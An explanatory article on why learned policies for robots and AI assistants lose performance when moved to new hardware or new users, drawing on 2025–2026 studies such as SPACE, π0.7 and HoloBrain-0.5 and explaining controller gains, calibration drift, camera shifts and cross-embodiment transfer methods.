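# AI systems across different devices and different users: why learned behaviour fails to carry over, and what helps

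## What changes when an AI system moves to a new device or a new user?

An AI system learns its behaviour on certain machines and from certain people's data. It often works less well when engineers copy it to other machines, where other people use it. This problem affects both robot arms and chatbots. Researchers discuss it under several names, including transfer, generalisation and distribution shift. Distribution shift means any difference between the conditions of training and the conditions of use.

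In robotics the question used to come up less often. Kadam and Parsa (2026) note in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, that robot learning long produced a separate system for each robot, task and environment. By late 2026 companies were selling single models for many different robots. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a service that adapts a model to recordings customers upload from their own robots. Customers then run the adapted model over the network. A wheel loader in Utah is among the machines that already use the company's models. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) offers a model for two-armed robots that were not in its training data, from $3 an hour, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* page advertises an "intelligence layer to power any kind of robot". Language-model assistants, meanwhile, run on many makes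 of chip and have more than a billion users.

### Policy, device and user

A policy is the rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. A learned policy is stored in the numbers of a neural network rather than written by hand. For example, a kitchen robot's policy takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs motion commands, while an assistant's policy takes in the conversation so far and outputs the next words.

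The device is the machine that runs the policy and carries out its commands. For an assistant, that means a phone or a server, with its chip and software. For a robot, the important part is its embodiment, which *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (Ai, Christensen and Su, 2026) defines broadly to include sensors, body shape, joints, motors and low-level controller. Two copies of one product can therefore be different devices. The paper lists manufacturing tolerances, payloads, calibration and controller settings among the things that vary within a single design. Even one robot changes over the years as its motors wear and its sensors drift.

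The user is the person whose wishes determine whether the result is good. This is not necessarily the person who bought the machine or recorded the training data.

Write J(π; d, u) for the expected score of policy π on device d for user u. To estimate it, run the policy many times on that device, have that user score every run, and take the average. In symbols,

J(π; d, u) = E[R_u(τ)],

where τ is one run, the sequence of observations and actions that π produces on d, and R_u(τ) is the score that u gives it. The device affects what happens in the run; the user affects what the run is worth. A sentence such as "the robot succeeds 90% of the time" names the policy and leaves out the device and the user.

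### Three kinds of change

Suppose a company trains a robot in Ana's kitchen to clear the drying rack, then copies the policy exactly to a second robot of the same model in Ben's kitchen.

A new device may change what the system observes. The camera on Ben's robot sits two centimetres lower, so a plate in the same place appears at different pixels. The policy outputs a command suited to a plate slightly farther away, and the gripper misses. Formally, the device has changed O_d(o | s), the probability of observation o when the world is in state s.

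Two robots can also have matching cameras but different motors, so that the same action has a different effect. A command that lifted a plate 30 centimetres in Ana's kitchen lifts it 27 in Ben's, and the plate hits the edge of the shelf. The device has changed P_d(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. This change may not be visible in a picture of the robot, since, as Ai and colleagues point out, robots that look alike can differ in their dynamics and in how their controllers respond. The closest equivalent for an assistant is that two chips can round the same calculation differently, so that the same question gets a different answer.

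Even when the camera and motors match exactly, learned behaviour can fail with a new user. The robot picks up Ben's cast-iron pan and puts it in the lower cupboard, where Ana keeps hers, but Ben wants his on the hob. The robot's movements were accurate, but Ben still has to fetch the pan because the standard of success, R_u, has changed.

Ben's home also has different cupboards and different light. Like new hardware, these differences change the picture and the response to a command, so they need no separate discussion here.

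Some made-up numbers show how to separate the device's share of a loss from the user's. Say Ana scores her own robot at 90 out of 100. She visits Ben, watches his robot work, and gives it 70. Ben gives those same runs 40. The whole fall is then

J(π; Ana's robot, Ana) − J(π; Ben's robot, Ben) = (90 − 70) + (70 − 40) = 50,

with 20 points due to the hardware and 30 to the change of owner. An ordinary before-and-after comparison would contain only the 90 and the 40, and an engineer who saw only those might spend months on the camera. (Had Ben visited Ana instead, the shares could have come out differently, since one owner may mind a dropped spoon more than the other does.)

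The usual remedy in machine learning is more data, here meaning recordings from other robots, homes and users, but it helps with some of these changes more than others. A policy trained on recordings from a thousand camera positions can learn to rely on where the plate stands relative to the gripper and ignore where it appears in the image. Training on recordings from many motors can help it learn to correct a movement that falls short. Kadam and Parsa report that data from other robots and environments was important to the performance of π0.5, a 2025 model from Physical Intelligence, in homes absent from its training. Xiaomi (2026) took this approach much further. It trained a model on 100,000 hours of recorded manipulation from more than 1,700 scenarios, with no particular robot's body in the data, and then added over 7,200 hours from robots in real homes, including recordings of them putting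 away kitchenware. The model's error in predicting actions fell steadily as data and model size grew, though this error does not directly measure how often a robot succeeds at a task in a real kitchen.

Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, finds that today's best manipulation policies are still highly sensitive to the shape and position of objects, to lighting and to the wording of instructions. He expects every deployed system to eventually meet a situation its training did not prepare it for, no matter how much data it was trained on.

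Ben's wishes pose a different problem. A third customer, Cara, might have an identical robot in an identical kitchen but want her pan in the cupboard. Both robots receive the same pictures and respond to commands in the same way, so the policy puts the pan on the hob, where Ben wants it, with the same probability p in both homes. If the right place scores 1 and any other place scores 0, J is p for Ben and at most 1 − p for Cara, so their average cannot exceed one half, however much training data was used.

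The old data don't record where Ben keeps his pan, so only something that comes from Ben can break the tie, such as a spoken instruction, a correction, a choice between two photographs, or perhaps just the sight of the pan already on the hob. The old data may well help a policy use such a hint, because they show where people tend to keep pans.

### How these systems learn

Most robot policies begin with imitation learning, or learning from demonstrations. A person steers the arm by remote control while a computer records the observation o and the command a at each moment. Behaviour cloning, the simplest version, adjusts the policy's numbers θ to make the recorded commands as probable as possible, by maximising the average of log π_θ(a | o). That formula doesn't include J, so if every demonstrator in Ana's kitchen put the pan in the cupboard, the policy learns to predict that the pan goes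 there, regardless of J. A well-known weakness of behaviour cloning is compounding error, which Agia counts among the causes of failure outside the training conditions. A small mistake brings the arm to a position that no demonstration covers, which makes the next prediction worse, and so on.

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) warn in *π0.7* that when demonstrators work in different ways, a model naively trained on their recordings averages the strategies together and performs none of them well. They label each recording with details such as its speed, any mistakes, and a quality score from 1 to 5, then request fast, high-quality, error-free work when the robot is in use. This lets the model learn from failed attempts too. But annotators assign the quality scores, so a 5 reflects an annotator's standard, which may differ from the user's.

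Language models go through another kind of training as well, from preference comparisons. A person reads two responses, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x and picks the better one. From many such choices a computer fits a reward model r(x, y), a function that gives each response a score. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

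where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to both scores changes nothing. Further training then pushes the language model towards responses with high scores, usually with a penalty for straying far from where it started.

The formula omits the user, u, and so assumes that the probability of preferring y₁ is the same for every user, as Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024) point out in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*. They consider this assumption reasonable for matters such as factual accuracy and safety, but doubtful for style, where pooled comparisons favour the majority's taste. They instead write the reward as r(x, y, u), where u is information about the user, the same u as in J(π; d, u).

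A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a vision-language model that has been trained further to output robot actions. The vision-language model it starts from is a network that has learned from web images and text to answer questions about pictures. The term dates from RT-2, a 2023 model that wrote its actions as text. Kadam and Parsa give the general form as π(A_t | o_t). The observation o_t consists of camera images, a written instruction and the robot's sensing of its own joints. A_t is a chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the robot carries out before the model is queried again. Most recent VLAs have between three and seven billion parameters. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released a VLA that Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls the company's most capable so far. Ben can use the written instruction to tell the robot "leave the pan on the hob", but only if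 he thinks to say it.

*Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that controls a four-legged Spot robot with an arm. To learn to use a pedal bin, the model first built a simulated copy of the bin to practise on. According to Kadam and Parsa, models of this type plan the task, write control code and run it, whereas a vision-language-action (VLA) model outputs actions directly.

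Fine-tuning means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller and more specific set of examples. It may change all of the model's numbers, or leave them unchanged and adjust a small added set. It needs far less data than training from scratch. Kadam and Parsa cite several studies in which a robot learned a new task from about 50 demonstrations. Physical Intelligence says its customers repeat a cycle in which they collect demonstrations, train the model, test it on the robot, and use the failures to decide what to record next. One firm needed four days of this to get a two-armed robot to smooth the rough edges off parts for its own assembly.

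What fine-tuning can fix depends on who gives the demonstrations and where. If Ben gave fifty demonstrations on his own robot, they would reflect his camera, his motors and his preferences, whereas fifty from a technician in the company's workshop would reflect only the hardware, at best.

Zero-shot use means applying a system to a new case with no examples of that case, and few-shot use means applying it with only a handful. Both terms depend on what counts as the case. The π0.7 model folded a T-shirt on a robot even though its training data contained no examples of that robot folding laundry, and it did as well as expert human operators who were steering the robot through the task for the first time. This was zero-shot for the combination of robot and task. A robot that is missing from the training data altogether, as in the Dream Labs offer, is a harder case, because the model has no recordings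 of that robot doing other work from which to learn how its sensors and motors behave. Ai, Christensen and Su therefore object to the word "unseen" on its own and ask researchers to state how the new robot differs from those in training and what information about it the policy receives.

### Three possible responses

The company that sends a robot to Ben can prepare for the move in three ways. Which one it chooses depends partly on what it can find out about him and his robot.

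It can train one fixed policy, π(a | o), on a wide range of devices and users, and aim for acceptable results with all of them. Researchers call this robust training. Ben's robot then runs the same policy as everyone else's.

Engineers can give the policy a description of the device and the user as extra input, π(a | o, d, u). *Qwen-VLA* (2026) does this for the device, using a text prompt that describes the robot, including how its arms are arranged, how often it accepts commands and what form the commands take. For a new robot, the engineers replace that text without changing the model. A note that Ben keeps his pan on the hob would give the policy similar information about the user.

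The policy can also adapt once it is running on the new device with the new user. One way is to fine-tune it on Ben's own demonstrations. Another is to give it the record of recent events as input, π(a | o, h), where h is the history so far, which changes its behaviour without changing the model's weights. For example, if the arm stops short of the shelf, the next command might reach higher. If Ben moves the pan back to the hob two evenings in a row, the robot might leave it there on the third.

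## Why can a robot policy fail on a second robot of the same model?

The same command can move two robots of the same model by different amounts, even when they run the same software, so a policy trained on one can fail on the other. In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on one Franka Research 3, an arm common in robotics laboratories, to move a box from the floor onto a desk. The policy succeeded in 98% of trials on that arm but 18% on another Franka Research 3.

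### Commands and motions

A policy rarely drives the motors directly. It sends a control command, usually a target position or a small displacement, and a low-level controller turns that command into motor torque. According to Yang, Finn and Sadigh (2026), in *Cross-Controller Transfer via In-Context Behavior Adaptation*, a learned policy typically issues 10 to 50 commands a second, while the controller runs 500 to 1,000 cycles a second. All the controllers they tested compute torque in the form

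τ = K(q_d − q) + D(q̇_d − q̇) + τ_ff,

where q is a joint's angle, q_d is its target angle, and a dot means speed. The K term works like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target, and the D term like a damper that resists sudden movement. The last term offsets the known weight and motion of the arm. Engineers call K and D the controller's gains.

A joint is pulled toward its target as if by a spring, so the pull weakens as the joint gets close. Friction or an unexpected load can then stop the joint early, and often the next command arrives before the joint reaches its target. In either case, the joint moves less than commanded. In the simulated two-armed robot of *RoboAda* (2026), the joints covered between 73% and 98% of the distance to their targets within one step.

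People who steer a robot arm by remote control compensate by eye when it moves less than commanded. Suppose robot 1 achieves 80% of each commanded displacement. To move its hand 10 mm, the operator has to command 12.5 mm, and behaviour cloning teaches the policy to output 12.5 mm too. This works on robot 1, but if robot 2 achieves only 70%, the same command moves its hand 8.75 mm. After 20 uncorrected steps, robot 1 has travelled 200 mm and robot 2 has travelled 175 mm, so robot 2's gripper closes 25 mm short.

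The policy could in principle detect the gap from its camera images. But it sends several commands from each chunk before it uses a new image, and the demonstrations contain few images of an arm that lags in this way.

Lee and colleagues attribute such differences to wear, manufacturing variation, different controllers or controller gains, and small set-up details such as cable tension. A single arm's response also varies, because a heavier object slows it and a higher control rate leaves it less time to carry out each command.

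### The two-arm experiment

Franka built one of the two arms in 2022 and the other in 2024. Lee and colleagues ran both arms with the same controller and the same settings for inertia and gravity compensation, to rule those out as causes. They then fine-tuned Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model on 50 demonstrations they had recorded on the first arm.

They also ran a simpler test without a policy. They recorded one motion of 180 steps on the first arm and replayed its commands 50 times on each arm from the same starting pose. The hand strayed from the recorded path by an average of 6.3 mm on the first arm and 32.6 mm on the second. The second arm responded differently to the same commands, and poor vision cannot explain the difference because a replay uses no camera.

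With 50 trials per arm, the fall from 98% to 18% is far too large to be luck. But the experiment covered only one pair of arms and one task, and it cannot separate the effect of two years of wear from differences in manufacture or cabling.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Adaptive VLA for Robust Robot Deployment*, found a similar problem in a ring-assembly task, and their results suggest that the loss varies a lot from one copy to the next. Their policy succeeded 95% of the time at the workstation where people had recorded the demonstrations. At two new workstations, whose robots nobody had calibrated, it managed 70% and 10%. (Workstations can differ in their cameras and mountings as well as their arms.)

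### Predicting the motion and correcting the command

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to train the policy on motions instead of commands. For each moment in a demonstration they compute

Δp_t = p_{t+1} − p_t,

the displacement of the hand between one recorded pose and the next, including its rotation. The policy learns to predict Δp_t. In the example above it would learn 10 mm, which means the same thing on either robot.

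Sending that prediction straight to the controller would not work, because robot 2 would turn 10 mm into 7 mm. A small linear model, the Action Adapter, therefore converts the desired displacement into a command for the particular arm:

u = WΔp + b.

A displacement has three components of position and three of rotation, so W is a six-by-six matrix and b is a list of six constants.

To find W and b, the arm makes ten short random movements of 50 steps each, which takes about a minute or less. A computer records each command u and the displacement Δp that followed, then chooses the W and b that minimise the sum of ‖WΔp + b − u‖² over all pairs. Along one direction, robot 2 would get W = 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and b = 0. A desired movement of 10 mm then becomes a command of 14.3 mm, and the hand moves 10 mm.

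The movements used to fit an adapter need to be varied. In a replay test, an adapter fitted to random movements had an error of 6.4 mm, compared with 67 mm for one fitted to circles and 144 mm for one fitted to squares.

The adapter then keeps adjusting while the robot works. After each command û_t, the robot measures the displacement it actually achieved, Δp_obs. Nobody knows what the perfect command for the desired displacement would have been, but û_t was by definition the right command for producing Δp_obs. The adapter's error on that pair is

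e_t = W_tΔp_obs + b_t − û_t,

and the least-mean-squares rule makes a small correction in proportion to it:

W_{t+1} = W_t − μe_t(Δp_obs)ᵀ and b_{t+1} = b_t − μe_t, with μ = 0.2.

If robot 2 picks up a heavy pan and its response falls from 70% to 60%, the 14.3 mm command moves the hand only 8.6 mm. The error is 1.43 × 8.57 − 14.29 = −2.04 mm, so b rises by 0.41 mm and the next command is 14.7 mm. The commands settle at 16.7 mm, which again produces 10 mm of motion. About 85% of that correction happens within ten steps, or two-thirds of a second at 15 commands a second. Nearly all of it comes from the change in b, because the rule for W multiplies the error by a displacement of only about 0.01 m.

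With this method the policy succeeded in 84% of trials on the second arm. Lee and colleagues also changed the conditions on a single arm:

| Change since training | Policy that predicts commands | SPACE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% |
| Second arm of the same model | 18% | 84% |
| Box weighs 530 g instead of 90 g | 0% | 92% |
| Controller stiffness halved | 25% | 95% |
| Controller stiffness raised by half | 0% | 100% |

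The policy that predicts commands gripped the heavy box but failed to lift it, plausibly because each command produced too little upward force. A 530-gram box weighs about 5.2 newtons. If the controller's spring had a stiffness of 400 newtons per metre (an invented figure), a command to rise 10 mm would pull upwards with only 4 newtons. The next command would start from the same height and pull no harder.

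Changes in stiffness caused errors. The stiffer arm moved too far and missed the box every time, while the softer arm caught the box on the edge of the desk.

When the control rate doubled from 15 to 30 commands a second, the success rate of the policy that predicts commands fell by 48%, because the arm had half as long to act on each command. SPACE kept its success rate at the higher speed and finished the task in 8.1 seconds instead of 12.4.

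The adapter needed both its initial fit and its online updates. Success on the box task was 15% without the online updates and 0% without the initial fit. The 15% result shows that the invented example is too simple in assuming a fixed ratio of motion to command. On a real arm, the ratio changes with the arm's pose, even within a single reach.

Lee and colleagues also tried two simpler alternatives to the adapter. Searching for gains that made the arm follow its commands closely gave a 20% success rate, and summing the displacements into absolute targets gave 45%. The adapter reached 94% in the same comparison.

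The same method let a Franka arm use data from a UR5, an arm from a different maker. Replaying UR5 commands on the Franka put the hand 116 to 170 mm off course, depending on the task. Replaying the recorded displacements through the adapter reduced the error to 15 to 20 mm. In a cloth-sweeping task, a policy trained only on UR5 demonstrations succeeded on the Franka 92% of the time with SPACE, but never when it predicted UR5 commands. For three other tasks, Lee and colleagues added 20 Franka demonstrations to 250 from the UR5, and SPACE beat the policy that predicts commands by an average of 30%. The policy that predicts displacements failed at all of these tasks without the adapter.

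SPACE can also use recordings that contain no robot commands. With 550 recordings of people using a hand-held gripper and 10 robot demonstrations, it did 50% better than training on the robot's commands.

They also trained on 6,614 recordings from DROID, a public collection of Franka demonstrations from many laboratories. SPACE outperformed the policy that predicts commands by 80 and 84 percentage points on two tasks with a marker and a cup. This comparison is less clean than the others because the marker and cup stayed in fixed places and DROID does not include the displacement commands used elsewhere in the study, so the policy that predicts commands had to learn a normalised velocity command instead.

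### Where displacement is not enough

Lee and colleagues name two limits of their adapter. It produces only commands that tell the hand how far to move and in what direction, so an arm that accepts only joint commands would need a different conversion, which they have not explored. A record of the hand's displacement also doesn't show how hard the robot is pressing on a table, because the hand can stay in the same place whether it presses gently or hard.

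Yang and colleagues' experiments suggest that converting a policy's commands to suit a different controller does not fully solve the problem with force. They consider a robot plugging in a USB connector. With a soft controller, a skilled operator presses the connector against the port and slides it sideways to find the opening. With a stiff controller, this jams the connector, so the operator lines it up carefully before contact. Converting the soft controller's commands for the stiff one reproduces the pressing and sliding, even though the stiff controller requires careful alignment first.

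The tests used a WidowX arm with combinations of task and controller that were missing from training. A policy given a model of the controller's response, estimated from calibration movements, succeeded 27% of the time. The success rate was 50% when the policy instead received recordings of skilled operation on another task under the same controller, and 75% when it received recordings of the target task under that controller. Correcting the command may therefore be enough for moving a box, but tasks that depend on contact can also require a change of technique.

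### Which gains and which commands?

Gains are adjustable, so two owners of the same model of arm may choose different ones. Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026) studied which gains make a policy easiest to learn by imitation in *Tune to Learn*. In simulation, they converted the same demonstrations to many gain settings, so the arm followed almost the same path each time and only the commands differed. Across six tasks, imitation worked best with low stiffness and high damping. Block stacking succeeded in 85.1% of trials with these gains and 39.0% with the others. Low stiffness and high damping also worked best on a real Franka arm, tested with 100 new demonstrations at each of four extreme settings.

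Their explanation starts from a single mass m under a controller with stiffness K_p and damping K_d. If the policy's command is wrong by δa, the resulting position error δq follows

m δq̈ + K_d δq̇ + K_p δq = K_p δa.

The command error enters as a force proportional to K_p, and damping drains away the motion it causes. For independent random errors of strength σ², the position error settles at a variance of

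σ²K_p / (2K_d).

Halving the stiffness or doubling the damping halves the variance. Soft controllers need larger commands, which are harder to predict, so policies trained with them had higher prediction error, but they still succeeded more often.

*Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared different forms of command, using more than 500 trained models and 13,000 trials on real robots. A command can specify joint angles or the pose of the hand, and either kind can be absolute ("go to this position") or relative ("move by this much"). Relative commands did better throughout. With the stronger of two model types, joint commands scored 88.0 on average when relative and 79.6 when absolute, and hand commands scored 82.9 and 71.9. Joint commands were usually better on a single robot, but hand commands did better when a policy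 learned from two different robots or started from a pretrained model.

The two studies are compatible, since one mainly varies the gains and the other varies the command. In both, the choice matters because a good interface keeps small prediction errors from growing into large position errors. Feng and colleagues show that when each command in a chunk is relative to the one before, errors add up, and in the worst case the total error of a 30-step chunk is about 19 times the error in the predictions. Making every command relative to the pose at the start of the chunk avoids this buildup, and it scored about 10% higher on average.

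SPACE only partly fits these findings. It describes motion by the hand's displacement, which Feng and colleagues would recommend for sharing data between robots. But it predicts the displacement from each step to the next, the form they found weaker, so a version that measures displacement from the start of each chunk would be worth testing.

Bronars and colleagues warn that using the next recorded pose as the command assumes that the arm follows commands perfectly. SPACE also uses the next pose, but its adapter removes that assumption. The version without an adapter failed completely, which supports the warning.

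Bronars and colleagues found that DROID's arms followed their commands with little lag, whereas Lee and colleagues found that the arms regularly moved less than commanded. They may both be right, because a lag of 2.5 mm is hard to see in a graph of a 200 mm reach but is a fifth of a single 12.5 mm step.

Soft gains might make it harder to copy policies between arms, because a weak spring leaves more of the motion to friction and load, which vary between units. Bronars and colleagues found that soft, heavily damped arms were the hardest to model accurately in simulation. However, when they moved policies from simulation to a real arm, stiff and heavily damped gains produced the largest errors, mostly through rapid shaking. Their imitation experiments did not involve a second arm, so the best gains for copying a policy to one remain unknown.

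### Joint zeros, cameras and drift

An arm can also follow every command exactly and still put its hand in the wrong place. Each joint has an encoder, a sensor that measures the joint's angle from a zero point. If the zero point is off by δ, a command for angle a sends the joint to a + δ, while the encoder still reads a. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the joint readings then look the same as in training, and the error shows only in the camera images.

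According to *Screw Attention* (2026), a Franka arm's hand is typically 3.3 to 8.8 mm from where the factory model of the arm's geometry puts it, which is equivalent to joint errors of about 0.2 to 0.4 degrees. In simulation, the success rate of that study's policy fell by less than two percentage points at errors of 0.25 and 0.5 degrees. Larger errors did much more harm in *RoboAda*, where an error of about 1.7 degrees in every joint command cut success at lifting a pot with two arms to 5%, and 2.9 degrees cut it to zero. Correcting the commands during use brought success back to 75% and 80%, respectively.

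*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) examined whether a wrong joint zero does more harm in the training data or on the robot in use. The team fine-tuned π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of passing a test tube between two hands and inserting it in a rack. With correct joint readings throughout, the precise part of the task succeeded in 63.3% of trials. When the team added offsets to 75 of the demonstrations, the success rate was essentially the same, at 66.7%. With offsets in all 100, it fell to 26.7%. Offsets that averaged out to zero were no better, at 20%.

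When the robot in use had a different zero point from the robot that recorded the data, all 30 trials failed. The team suggests that the policy had learned from mixed data to rely more on its cameras. Old recordings from badly calibrated robots may therefore still be useful if some of the data match the robot in use.

Differences in camera position can also make a policy fail. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models*, calculate that turning a camera by 5 degrees moves the target by 21 pixels in an image 256 pixels wide. They cite a simulated benchmark in which camera changes cut the success rate of π0, the predecessor of π0.5, from 94% to 16%, and another study in which moving the robot's base by about 3 cm halved the success rate. In *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), a policy trained from one viewpoint succeeded 6.3% of the time after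 a shift of 15 degrees.

Training a policy on several camera viewpoints helps more on some tasks than on others. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested real robots with cameras in new positions. On a task with a headphone stand, a policy given ordinary training on mixed views succeeded in 5 of 30 trials, and a policy trained to choose consistent actions across views succeeded in 14. The second policy succeeded in all 30 trials with a laptop lid, probably because the lid is larger and needs less precise alignment.

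Li and colleagues instead measure the shift and undo it. They use the joint angles to compute where the arm should be, then find it in an image from a depth camera. They can't tell from this alone whether the camera or the robot has moved, because both can change the arm's appearance in the same way. If the base has moved 5 cm, the arm would reach 5 cm away from every object, but if only the camera has moved, the correct reach is unchanged. To tell which has moved, they compare the background with an earlier picture of the empty table. On a real UR5e arm, the method raised the success rate after such shifts by 36.7 percentage points. However, it depends on correct joint angles, so a badly set joint zero would cause errors.

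Methods that use calibration can be sensitive to calibration errors. *Shadow* (2025) transfers policies between robots by masking the arm in the camera image, which requires knowing the camera's exact position. Typical errors of 1 cm and 5 degrees cut its success on a mug task from 98% to 64%, and errors twice as large cut it to 20%.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends calibrating and checking the camera, tool and force sensor of every robot separately, because values from one machine may be wrong for another with the same parts. The humanoid-robot maker Figure considers manual calibration impractical across a fleet. In *Helix Accelerating Real-World Logistics*, Figure instead uses a second model to estimate the position of each robot's hands from that robot's own cameras. The company reports that a policy trained on data from one robot then performed comparably on several others.

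Even a careful calibration goes out of date. In *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* (2026), Jayaraj, a hardware executive at an agricultural robotics company, writes that cameras shift, tools wear and friction changes after a customer has accepted a robot. When a robot starts to fail, he writes, the team often starts by comparing the last good cycle with the faulty one before blaming the policy. The Maniformer team recommends putting the robot in a standard pose before it starts work, comparing its joint readings with the expected values, and correcting the zero of each joint separately.

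## Can one policy control robots with different bodies?

One policy can control robots with different bodies, and a few have worked on arms they were not trained on. Most of the evidence comes from robots picking up, moving and folding objects, usually with two-fingered grippers.

Arms of different designs may need different movements for the same task, a problem that two copies of one arm do not have. SPACE made up for much of the difference between two arms by correcting each command, and it even let a Franka use recordings from a UR5. But a short arm may have to grasp a cup from the side where a long arm would grasp it from above. Correcting the long arm's commands does not turn one grasp into the other, so a policy for both arms has to choose movements that suit each arm.

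### Pooling data from many robots

In 2023 a group of robotics laboratories released Open X-Embodiment, a pool of recordings from 22 types of robot. It was a test of whether a policy trained on the whole pool would control a given robot better than one trained only on that robot's recordings.

*OXE-AugE* (Ji, Polavaram and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on several types of robot improved transfer, but that the pooled data was very uneven. Four robots supplied over 85% of the real recordings, and most of the 60 or more datasets showed a single robot in one fixed setting. A network trained on such data can learn to associate a certain table with a certain arm and miss what the arms have in common. Policies trained on the pooled data, such as Octo, OpenVLA and π0, often still needed fine-tuning on a new robot, even one that looked and moved much like a robot in the data.

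### What counts as a new robot?

Suppose the training data show robot A folding shirts and robot B stacking cups, and engineers then want robot B to fold a shirt. The task is new for B, so the policy has to combine what it learned about B's body with what it learned from A about folding shirts.

If a robot trained to fold shirts is given a different gripper for the same task, its body has changed only slightly, and most of what the policy learned about the arm still holds.

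Or they might bring in robot C, which appears nowhere in the data.

Papers use "zero-shot" for all three, although a good result with robot B is weak evidence of how well a policy will work with robot C. The boundaries between the three are also a matter of judgement. For example, replacing a gripper with a five-fingered hand leaves the arm unchanged but greatly changes the view from a wrist camera.

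### A shared command format

The oldest way to train one network on many robots is to give their commands a common form. A command can specify the hand's displacement and rotation, as in SPACE, with one more number for the gripper. Each robot then carries out the command using inverse kinematics, which calculates joint angles that put the hand in a given pose. Open X-Embodiment aligned its data roughly this way.

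Another option is to share most of the network and keep a separate last stage for each robot. If o is the observation, a shared network f computes features f(o), and robot k's own output head h_k turns them into a command:

a = h_k(f(o)).

The shared part can learn from every robot what a cup looks like and where to hold it, while h_k learns how many joints robot k has and what its numbers mean. A related method uses one long list of numbers for all robots, reserves places in it for each robot's joints and fills the unused places with zeros. Piseno, Tevet and Liu (2026) point out in *Cloak* that a new robot has no trained head in the first design and no familiar places in the list in the second, so it needs new data or another learned module.

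Hand commands avoid that problem and had an advantage in Feng and colleagues' tests with two robots, but they don't always transfer better than joint commands. Ai and colleagues used the predecessors of π0.7 to compare how well the two types of command transfer between robots. They found no clear difference and used joint commands for their main tests.

### Describing the robot's joints

A policy can also receive a description of the body it controls. Robot makers usually supply one as a URDF, a text file that lists the robot's rigid parts, the joints between them and the axis of each joint. But these files follow different conventions, so two of them may describe the same elbow with differently oriented axes and give different numbers for the same bend.

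Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report*, rewrite every file so that each joint turns about, or slides along, its own z-axis. Suppose a joint originally turns by angle q about an axis a. Let T be the fixed transform from the previous part to the joint, and X the transform from the joint to whatever is attached beyond it. The attached part's position is then

T · R_a(q) · X,

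where R_a(q) is a rotation by q about a. Choose a rotation S that carries the z-axis onto a. Turning about a is the same as undoing S, turning about z and applying S again, so R_a(q) = S · R_z(q) · S⁻¹. The position becomes

(T · S) · R_z(q) · (S⁻¹ · X).

The new file stores T · S and S⁻¹ · X in place of T and X. The joint now follows the common convention, but each joint angle still puts every part of the robot where it did before, and old recordings remain valid.

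HoloBrain-0.5 also takes as input the number of joints between any two parts of the robot. On a two-armed robot, its predecessor counted the joints from one hand down to the base and up the other arm, which put the hands far apart. Lin and colleagues link the two hands directly because hands holding the same object often have to move together. They trained the model on about 10,000 hours of recordings from 15 kinds of body, including the human hand.

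OmniAct, a policy from the University of Washington and other institutions, relates the joints to the camera images. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniAct*, use the joint angles and the known camera positions to compute where each joint lies in three dimensions as seen from each camera, and which way its axis points. The network receives these positions alongside the images, so it can relate an elbow to the shelf that the elbow might hit. It also receives each joint's current position in the form

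p = κ(q − c),

where c is the middle of the joint's range and κ converts the units. A value near zero means that the joint has room to move both ways.

The network has 12 slots for a robot's joints and other marked points. These fill the slots from the end, so the gripper always occupies the last ones, however many joints come before it. The network outputs a change in position for each joint and a motion for the hand.

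### Hiding or repainting the robot

Many robots carry a camera on the wrist, where the gripper fills a large part of every image. A policy trained with one gripper adapts to images that contain it. Cloak hides the gripper from the policy. It uses the robot's description file, joint angles and camera position to work out which pixels the gripper covers, and marks them. The vision network divides the image into 256 patches, and Cloak treats a patch as hidden if more than half of its pixels are marked.

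The network combines information from different patches through attention, in which patch i gives patch j a weight

w_ij = exp(s_ij + A_j) / Σ_k exp(s_ik + A_k),

where s_ij is a learned measure of how relevant j is to i. Cloak sets A_j to zero for visible patches and to minus infinity for hidden ones. Since exp(−∞) = 0, hidden patches contribute nothing.

The outline of the hidden area could still reveal which gripper the robot has, so during training Piseno and colleagues add random rounded shapes to the outline and cut random discs out of the area. With Cloak, users can train without knowing which new robot they will use. *Shadow*, the earlier masking method, requires them to know this because it covers the outlines of both the old and the new robot.

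The policy's commands still need converting for the new robot. Cloak computes where each command would put the original gripper's two fingertips, then uses inverse kinematics to move two of the new robot's fingertips to the same positions. On a five-fingered hand, it uses the thumb and middle finger.

OXE-AugE changes the training images instead. Software removes the robot from each frame, fills in the background and draws in a simulated robot making the same hand motion. If the new arm can't reach every point, the software shifts the arm's base until it can, or discards the recording. Ji and colleagues augmented 16 datasets from Open X-Embodiment with up to nine robots, which produced over 4.4 million recordings, more than three times the original number. They suggest that the variety teaches a policy to attend to the gripper's position relative to the object, because the arm's shape and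 colour no longer predict anything.

Repainting assumes that every robot can do the task with the same hand motion. It can show a short arm picking up a cup from above, but it can't generate the side grasp that the short arm may need instead.

### Generating new bodies

Researchers can also use a computer to generate new robot designs. Fan and colleagues note that earlier studies, including *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), had trained policies on hundreds of bodies, but mostly for walking. For OmniAct, they generated arms with six, seven or eight joints and varied the lengths, joint limits, motors, weights and grippers.

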